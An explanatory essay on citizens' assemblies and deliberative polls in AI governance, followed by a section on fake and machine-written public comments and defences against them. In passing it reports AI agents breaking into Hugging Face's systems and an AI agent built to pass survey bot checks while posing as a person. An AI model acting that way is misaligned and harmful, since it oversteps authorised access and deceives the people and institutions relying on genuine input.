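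The public has stayed wary since then. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in how the pollsters worded the question probably explain part of that range. In a Carnegie Endowment survey (2025), majorities of Californians favoured putting safety before innovation.

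Polls are a poor guide to what a government should do next. In the introduction to an interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) writes that polls only broadly indicate how people would judge particular proposals. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast hasn't said whether they would accept delayed medical treatments or a smaller lead over China in return for slowing it down. Most people have never had a reason to work that out. Deliberative methods give a small group the time and information to do so.

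### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers vary the details, but an assembly of 100 people might go like this:

1. A sponsor, usually a government, sets the question and the budget, and says how it will respond to the result.
2. The organiser sends invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen households, and perhaps 400 people volunteer.
3. The organiser sets quotas so that the assembly will match the population on age, sex, region and education. A computer then draws 100 of the 400 volunteers at random within those quotas. This is a stratified lottery.
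4. Over several weekends, members read briefing papers and question experts and campaigners. A board of people with opposing views often checks the papers beforehand.
5. Members discuss the evidence in groups of eight to ten. A facilitator in each group keeps talkative members from taking over and takes no side.
6. The members draft recommendations and vote on them. Many assemblies adopt only those that win a large majority, such as 75 or 80 percent.
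7. The sponsor replies.

The quotas correct only for what the organiser measures. Suppose 30 percent of the population follows news about AI closely, and these people are three times as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They will make up 56 percent of the volunteers, and quotas for age and region won't reduce that share. An organiser can ask volunteers about their interests and opinions and set quotas for those too, as Britain's climate assembly did with concern about climate change. Paying members and covering their childcare also brings in people who would otherwise have to refuse.

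The draw can be unfair. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues (2021) found that the software that organisers had been using gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, and they wrote an algorithm that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow. Recruiters can also cheat. In 2018 Ireland removed seven replacement members from its citizens' assembly after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

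A small assembly can't measure public opinion precisely. Even a perfectly random group of 100 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 55 votes in favour of a proposal would not show that most of the country would support it after studying it in a similar way. This is one reason to require large majorities.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure opinion better. It uses a larger sample, often several hundred people, who each fill in a private questionnaire instead of voting on a shared text. After answering it for the first time, participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same questionnaire again.

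A control group answers both questionnaires and skips everything in between. The estimated effect of taking part is

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change)

Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 44 percent in the control group. The effect of deliberation is 15 − 4 = 11 points. The other 4 points probably reflect something that happened to everyone, such as a frightening news story. Ideally the organiser assigns volunteers to the two groups at random, because a control group of people who declined to attend may have differed from the participants from the start.

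A second control group can separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. In *California Considers*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, used two control groups in a poll of more than 700 people about California's future. Only one of the groups watched the video briefing. If a video-only group in the licensing example rose from 40 to 50 percent, the briefing would account for 6 of the 11 points and the discussion for 5.

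### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tried

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, according to Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

One of the winning teams, led by Andrew Konya, had Americans write rules for how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants answered prompts and rated one another's answers, GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules, and experts and the public revised them. Between 75 and 81 percent of the public supported the final rules, and support was at least 70 percent in every group the team checked, including both parties. The team reported that the process could run in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for about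 $10,000. That is cheap, but rules with such broad support may be vague about hard cases.

OpenAI set up a small team in 2024 to continue this work. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to rank answers from its models and compared their preferences with the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. It then changed the rules in some of the places where the two differed. Landemore, who advised the original program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She also wants companies to fund much larger consultations, so she has a reason to emphasise how small the program was.

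In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further by asking about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. The sample roughly matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

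About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Researchers then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social group. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public caused the improvement, since staff merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions, and their wording may have mattered as much as the ideas. Participants also never talked to one another, so the trial was more like an elaborate survey than an assembly.

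Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution published in January 2026, with help from some outside experts and the model. In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. The interviews reached about 80 times as many people as the 2023 trial, but the interviewees did not draft principles.

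Meta is the only one of the three to have run large deliberative polls. In 2022 it worked with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to ask nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries how to deal with bullying in virtual reality. After the discussions, support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. Meta then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. The first brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who were fairly comfortable with humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to one.

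Meta said the forums would inform its work, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did. To show an effect, Meta would have to name a feature it changed because of what participants said and explain what it had planned before. In 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle and PayPal in a forum on AI agents that Stanford organised. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to steer the questions, though all the sponsors still sell or use AI products.

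### Taiwan and Belgium

In early 2024 Taiwan was full of online advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities recommended fraudulent investments. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to invite people to an online deliberation. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to match the population, and in March they spent a day discussing the problem in groups of about ten. More than 85 percent supported the main proposals, which included making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement.

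The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May, and the legislature passed it in July. Large platforms must now verify advertisers' identities and can face fines if they don't. No other public deliberation on AI has such a close match between what participants asked for and what became law. But Taiwan had already made platforms liable for some fraudulent investment advertisements in 2023, so officials were probably planning stricter rules before the text messages about the deliberation went out. The deliberation may have mattered most as political cover, because it let ministers tell the platforms that a cross-section of the public wanted strict rules.

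Belgium convened a public panel on AI too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's most important AI law. While it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in 2024, Belgium invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends between February and April discussing AI in the European Union. Negotiators had already agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting. The members could only advise the EU on what to do next.

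### Engaged California

On May 7, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom invited every California resident to fill in a questionnaire about how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do about it. A smaller group reflecting the state's workforce was then to discuss the ideas live (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The questionnaire closed on July 2 (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Organisers drew the smaller group by lottery from people who had filled in the questionnaire and wanted to take part (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*).

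California's selection process makes its participants less representative than Taiwan's. Taiwan invited people at random and then selected among those who agreed, while California's lottery could draw only from residents who had heard about the program and cared enough to respond. An open online form is also easier to flood with fake responses.

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports more than 2,700 participants, or about one in every 14,000 Californians. That figure combines the questionnaire with the live discussions, so many participants may have answered the questionnaire without deliberating with anyone.

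The state published its report on October 13. According to Newsom's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of these is mainly about jobs, which is odd for a consultation on work. Participants may have widened the subject, or the analysis may have. Staff used a language model to find themes in the comments and sort them, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. The state also released the raw data, so outside researchers could check which explanation is right.

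In May, Newsom signed an executive order directing state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". The California Governor's Office (2026) said the results would help inform all the work started under the order. The commitment is loose, because a department can reject a recommendation it dislikes by calling it impracticable, and nobody is responsible for challenging that judgment.

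The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of a bill to make the program permanent, describes stronger protections. As amended in April, the bill would let legislative leaders and a cabinet secretary choose the topics, and bar outside funders from taking part in that choice or in the deliberation. The program would also have to report each year on who took part, what they recommended and what had happened to the previous year's recommendations. The last requirement seems the most useful, because it would let journalists see which ideas the state had dropped. The analysis lists no opponents. One supporter, Project Liberty, builds deliberation platforms and has an institute that advises the program, so it would benefit from the program becoming permanent.

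| Trial | Participants | How they got in | Did they discuss it with one another? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 | Sample matched to the US population, then screened for familiarity with AI | No, they voted on statements | One principle in the constitution for Claude 3 |
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | Samples from 32 countries | Yes, in small online groups | A promise to use the results |
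| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 | Random text messages, then selection to match the population | Yes, for one day online | A law four months later that included similar measures |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Random selection | Yes, over three weekends | Recommendations for later EU policy |
| California, 2026 | More than 2,700 | Open invitation, then a lottery for the live forums | Only those in the forums | An order to use the findings where practicable |

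### How much deliberation changes people's views of AI

None of these results shows what participants would have thought without the event. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2024) tested this by running a deliberative poll on AI in public services as an experiment with a control group. Participants considered three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, choosing unemployed people for a welfare-to-work program, and advising on parole. They learned more about these uses than the control group and became more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions.

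Learning about AI may not generally make people like it more. The participants learned about fairly modest tools that officials would supervise. People who spent a weekend learning how AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems might well come out more worried. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

The size of the change seems to vary greatly by subject. Support for Meta's video proposal rose by 12 points. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Both figures are before-and-after changes, without the control group's change subtracted, and both are among the results that organisers chose to highlight. A poll that asks about dozens of proposals will nearly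 always find a few large changes, so the average change across all the questions would be a better guide.

Researchers also know little about how long participants' changed opinions last after a deliberation ends. This is harder to study for AI, because a new model or incident can shift public opinion within months.

### Landemore's plan and the stag hunt

Landemore would like to do all this for the whole world. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for choosing citizens by lottery. In August 2026 she wrote an essay prompted by a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. She noticed that the statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

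Her plan has three stages, and each could replace the results of the one before:

- **Within months:** chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should and should never do, and AI models would draft a global constitution from the answers.
- **Next:** people from around the world would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- **If time allows:** countries would hold citizens' assemblies and perhaps referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text.

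The first stage would be quick because the companies can already reach about a billion people each. But it would also put them in charge of a consultation about how they should be governed. Landemore acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy, and cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average person and understated the differences between cultures. She suggests using several models so that there is a record of where they disagree. This would reduce the influence of any single model's quirks, but not of biases that all the models learned from similar data.

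Some evidence suggests that AI can do the facilitator's job. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system that reads each member's opinion and writes a statement the whole group might accept. In tests involving more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, so people who already trust AI might be overrepresented.

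In September, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the pace of frontier AI. Labs fear losing to other labs, and the United States and China fear losing to each other. The two writers think both contests resemble a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. In AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

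Some invented numbers show why trust matters in this game. The table gives the value of each outcome to one lab.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing down is better when p is more than two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to slow down will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Landemore and Tang argue that the labs and governments need assurance more than coercion. They want verification, so that each side can see what the other is doing, and a witness that everyone finds credible. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

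The argument depends on the table's value of 3 for racing alone. If that value were 5, a lab would do better to race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness could solve. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes that puts a very high value on racing alone. Evidence about the risks might change his mind, since a lead is worth little if the winning model can't be controlled, but a lay assembly is unlikely to provide that evidence.

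It is also unclear what an assembly could witness. Its members couldn't inspect a data center themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. A government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly. The members could still usefully choose the evaluators and decide how much risk is acceptable, which the labs now largely do themselves.

### Building a global assembly

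A global assembly has some precedent. In 2021 organisers of a Global Assembly on climate drew 100 points on a map of the world, weighted by population, and local groups near those points recruited candidates. The members met online with interpreters and presented a declaration at the UN's climate conference in Glasgow, where they had no formal role in the negotiations. A successor was being set up by 2025, with climate again as its first subject, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

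An assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. These proportions are fair to individuals, but the American government would be unlikely to defer to a body with four Americans, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. Giving the United States and China more seats would make their cooperation more likely but would make the assembly less representative.

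Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, is working more gradually to make local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, runs the campaign for now. Supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. The campaign published a white paper around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, followed by recommendations for how the next dialogue could support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to run its own assembly.

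Local assemblies are cheaper than a global one and don't need permission from Washington or Beijing. Communities can also make some decisions themselves, such as whether a school or hospital should use an AI system. But they have no power over frontier labs. Someone would also have to summarise a hundred local reports, and that person's judgement would matter a great deal.

### Who sets the question and the briefing

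Sponsors have usually asked about matters they were comfortable discussing. The companies asked how their products should behave, but not whether they should build the next model. An assembly can answer a narrow question sincerely and still give its sponsor a convenient result.

Letting members choose the subject may not satisfy critics either. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments might then have cited that verdict for decades. The worry is reasonable, but an organiser who adds catastrophic risk to the agenda because members would otherwise neglect it is steering them,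 just as a company would be if it left the subject out.

Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of citizens, drawn by lot, that picks the subjects for separate citizens' assemblies. Politicians can suggest subjects, but the council decides.

Lay members also depend on their experts. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest, and found that most of the change in jurors' opinions came while they were taking in information, before the formal discussion. If AI assemblies work the same way, the choice of briefing matters more than the choice of facilitator. Witnesses from one lab, or from one group of funders, could change an assembly's opinions a great deal without saying anything false.

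Organisers can reduce this danger by letting opponents check the briefing and letting members call some of their own witnesses. They could also test for it by splitting a large sample in two, having a different but equally qualified team brief each half, and comparing the results. If the halves reached similar conclusions, outsiders could be fairly confident that the briefers had not decided the result. If they didn't, the sponsor would learn that its question depended too much on disputed facts for an assembly to settle. The test would roughly double the cost, which for an online poll is still small compared with what AI companies spend on lobbying.

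### What happens to the recommendations

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or regulators. He later rejected some of them, and the government weakened others. The convention's 150 members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion did better because its recommendations led to a referendum, in which voters approved a change to the constitution by about two to one. The assembly had no power to change the law, but the government couldn't easily drop the subject once a vote was scheduled.

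Digital consultations seem particularly easy to ignore. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* examined projects from the Obama administration and Singapore. They warned that online platforms can attract plenty of participation without giving people real influence, unless institutions commit to acting on what participants say.

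The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and proposes studying enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. An assembly disbands after it reports, but a union or church can still object the following year if nobody has acted. Organisers could pay a few assembly members to follow up on the recommendations for a year or two, or arrange in advance for a permanent organisation to do so.

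Making recommendations binding would keep them from being ignored, but companies and governments would have a much stronger motive to influence the members if 100 people could stop the release of a model. It is safer to require a reply, as in the German-speaking region of Belgium, where parliament has to debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any.

### Keeping up with events

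California's questionnaire opened in May, and the state published its report in October. In those five months, the US government blocked and later restored two of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI company staff asked for a way to slow development. Participants answered the questionnaire before most people knew about the break-in.

Advocates disagree about whether the slowness of deliberation is a problem. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that randomly selected panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep pace with technological change. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, suggests in *AI governance* that deliberation might slow things down just enough for decisions to become legitimate and take account of safety. However, a slower process would slow the labs only if they had to wait for it.

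A more practical answer is to give assemblies only the tasks that suit them. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 blog post, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, and officials should handle emergencies within limits that an assembly helped set. Of these four tasks, the review afterwards seems the most neglected. For example, an assembly could have spent the autumn examining whether the Commerce Department had good reasons to block Anthropic's models in June, without having to answer within a week.

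The process can also be faster than California's. Taiwan's participants needed one day, and the rules on medical advice took two weeks. Most of the delay in a full assembly comes from recruiting members and teaching them the basics, which a standing assembly would need to do only occasionally. If it had 120 members serving one-year terms and replaced ten each month, at least 110 would already know the subject when an incident happened.

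## Fake, mass-produced and low-quality participation

The organiser of a lottery knows whom it invited. An agency that accepts comments from anyone often can't tell who sent them, and American law doesn't require commenters to give their names. Complaints about "fake" participation usually mix up four problems:

- Someone submits comments under invented or stolen names.
- A campaign pays to recruit real people and hides who is paying.
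- A real person sends a comment that an AI model wrote.
- A real person writes a sincere comment that tells officials nothing they can use.

False identities are always fraudulent, but organised campaigns, chatbot-written comments and comments without evidence can be legitimate. A union can fairly email its members a draft letter as long as it signs its name. Organising becomes astroturfing when organisers present paid support as spontaneous. A chatbot can help someone with poor English make a good point, and people are entitled to send an angry email with no evidence in it. A rule that treats all four as cheating will therefore punish many people who have done nothing wrong.

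### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

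People submitted fake comments on both sides of the net neutrality debate. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign against net neutrality that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed these people had agreed to join the campaign. One lead generator used details from a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators never found out who sent another 1.6 million supporting it.

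According to internal documents, the broadband group wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules that December, but the fake comments probably didn't decide the matter, since Pai had proposed the repeal himself and said the number of comments mattered less than their substance. The fakes did hide what real commenters thought. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, identified about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or duplicates and found that 99.7 percent opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments aren't a fair sample of the public, but officials couldn't have learned even these people's views from the totals.

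Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021 and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. The broadband companies paid no penalty. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role, but found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced about a million more fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

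### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. According to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026), its staff spent nearly two years on rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules seven to five, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them.

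The Los Angeles Times later obtained public records and reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media reported that Klink had ties to industry and that environmental and health groups had asked officials to investigate.

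It is still unclear which of the four problems this was. The platform may have written fresh wording for real people who agreed to send it, or used people's names without asking. The Times reported that agency staff had contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and that at least three said they had written nothing. Those denials are enough to justify an investigation, but not to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false.

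The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, and most board members are local politicians, who have reason to worry about 20,000 angry residents. But LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* reported that the gas industry was also lobbying openly, and some opponents were plainly sincere. In a file of opposing letters published by South Coast AQMD (2025), one writer warns, partly in capitals, that people on very limited incomes would move to Arizona or Nevada. Officials could do little with most of that letter, but the writer also asks whether the region's infrastructure could handle the extra demand for electricity, which is a fair question with a factual answer.

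Neither case was about AI policy, but agencies collect comments on AI in much the same way, and the companies that sell these campaigns would presumably work for an AI company or its opponents. Such a campaign would be affordable, since the broadband group's $4.2 million is about half of what the super PAC Leading the Future spent against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. No investigator has documented a comparable fraud in a consultation on AI, but most of the comments individuals submitted on the White House's AI Action Plan were too short to contain an argument.

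### How well machines pass for people

In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2021 that investigators had caught the net neutrality fraud because it was crude, with many of the comments repeating the same sentences. AI could word each one differently.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments, then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

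The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a much larger test in 2020. Students at Cornell wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control, health and education. The researchers gave 12 of these letters as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and had it write more. They sent about 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner counted replies because asking legislators to spot the machine-written emails would have put them on guard. Writing for Brookings, they reasoned that a busy legislator wouldn't answer a clearly robotic letter.

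Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the letters written by people and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so something about GPT-3's letters put a few offices off. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* therefore slightly overstates the result. Reply rates were virtually identical on guns and health, and GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though that difference could easily be chance. A reply also doesn't show that a legislator changed a vote, or even read the letter, since staff answer much of the mail. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

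Surveys are also vulnerable to fake participation. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes online surveys. He gave it an invented age, income and set of opinions, and it answered in character, took a realistic time to read each page and made occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human participant typically earns about $1.50, so someone could profit by having agents complete surveys.

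Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. These low numbers are less alarming given how close the polls were. If a candidate leads by 15 people in a sample of 1,500, 16 fake responses for the opponent will reverse the result. The study shows what an agent could do but doesn't measure how many survey participants are already agents. Consultations on AI are still at risk, because several have used online questionnaires.

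Contests and tests of skill can be flooded too. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data between computers, used to pay outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven before. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, blamed much of the decline on AI-written reports and ended the payments in January 2026. People could write reports with almost no effort and without faking an identity, but a volunteer still had to read each one.

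### What each defence can stop

| Defence | False identities | Hidden paid campaigns | Machine-written text | Uninformative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stops most | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Proof of personhood | Stops most | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lottery invitations | Stops nearly all | Keeps organisers from packing the group | Works if people meet in person | Helps if members get a briefing |
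| Grouping duplicate arguments | Makes volume useless | Makes volume useless | Makes volume useless | Saves reading time |
| Weighing reasons | Makes volume useless | Makes volume useless | Weak, since AI can write plausible reasons | Gives them little weight |

The simplest identity check is to email the commenter a link that they have to click before the agency accepts the comment. This would have exposed many of the broadband campaign's fake comments if the lead generators had used people's real email addresses. It wouldn't stop someone who controls thousands of disposable addresses. An agency could ask for a passport or tax number instead, but it would then hold a list of who had criticised the government, which hackers or a later administration might want to use.

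Even a good check lets some fake comments through. Suppose 10,000 real people and 100,000 bots try to comment, and a check stops 95 percent of the bots but also deters 20 percent of the people. The agency receives 8,000 real comments and 5,000 fake ones. Its totals are still unreliable, and 2,000 people who wanted to comment did not.

Proof of personhood aims to confirm that each participant is a different human being without revealing who they are. An issuer checks a person once, face to face or against an official document, and certifies a secret number that stays on the person's phone. When the person comments, the phone combines the secret with the name of the consultation to produce a code:

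code = H(secret, consultation)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but makes it practically impossible to work out the input from the output. The phone also produces a mathematical proof that the secret has a valid certificate, without revealing the secret. If the same person comments twice in one consultation, the codes match and the agency rejects the second comment. The person's code is different in another consultation, so nobody can link their comments across the two.

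This protects privacy better than a passport check, but people can still sell or lend their credentials, and a real person can still paste in a chatbot's text. The issuer also gains a lot of power. The best-known private scheme, World, scans people's irises, and regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it in 2024 to stop collecting the scans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World. If a government used it for a consultation on AI, a company he helped start would decide who counted as a person in a debate about how to regulate OpenAI.

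Inviting people by lottery avoids most of these problems. Invented names don't help an attacker if they aren't on the invitation list, and a campaign whose supporters make up 1 percent of the population can expect about 1 percent of the invitations. But anyone who isn't drawn has no chance to speak, including someone who has noticed a fault that everyone else missed. An invited person could also let an AI agent answer an online questionnaire, so the protection is strongest when members meet in person.

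The cheapest defence is for an agency to group comments by argument and consider each argument once, so that the 8.5 millionth copy adds nothing. Officials then lose a rough measure of how strongly people feel, and organisations that can pay for data and lawyers gain an advantage over people who know only that a system treated them badly. An agency can reduce that advantage by treating specific accounts of personal experience as evidence, since officials can check a statement such as "The benefits office's software cut off my payments in March, and nobody could tell me why."

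Weighing reasons also takes time. Reading 20,000 different comments for five minutes each would take one person about 1,670 hours, or ten months of work. AI makes it easy to produce that many different comments, and some may cite invented studies that take much longer than five minutes to check.

These defences don't reveal who paid for a campaign, and neither do face-to-face meetings. In 2017 and 2018, people in matching T-shirts came to public meetings in New Orleans to support a new power plant. Some were actors paid $60 to attend or $200 to give a speech. The city council fined the power company, Entergy, $5 million but let the plant go ahead. The remedy is to require campaigns to disclose their funding, with penalties for the client as well as the contractor. The fines would need to exceed what the decision is worth to the company, because smaller ones will deter few companies.

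### Who drops out when checks tighten

The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people, most of them in poorer countries, have no official proof of identity. A global consultation on AI that required a passport or national identity card would exclude them. In rich countries, people who drop out are more likely to have documents but be afraid to show them, such as a worker without legal immigration status whose employer uses AI to monitor staff. An engineer who wants to warn a regulator about a lab may stay silent if the lab could identify them.

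An identity check can change the result of a consultation as well as its size if it deters some groups more than others. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 commenters are migrants and casual workers, and the check deters half of them but only a tenth of everyone else. The agency ends up with 8,200 comments, and the group's share falls from 20 to 12 percent. The agency might believe it had cleaned up its data when most of the people it had lost were those it hears from least. It could limit the damage by offering several ways to prove identity, including in person at a library, and by not publishing names.

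Checks for machine-written text exclude a different group, non-native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and such wording is common among people with a smaller vocabulary. Newer detectors may be better, but detecting AI text is a doubtful way to find fake comments. A care worker who dictates her experience to a chatbot and sends the tidied version has made a real comment, while a lobbyist may hide who his client is in a comment he wrote without AI.

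### Can AI pick out the good submissions?

An agency with 20,000 comments will be tempted to let AI decide which ones deserve a human reader. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a similar skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident about both scores.

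The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points, and no model except Fable 5 was statistically distinguishable from guessing. The lowest score was about 41 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so being good at other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about research.

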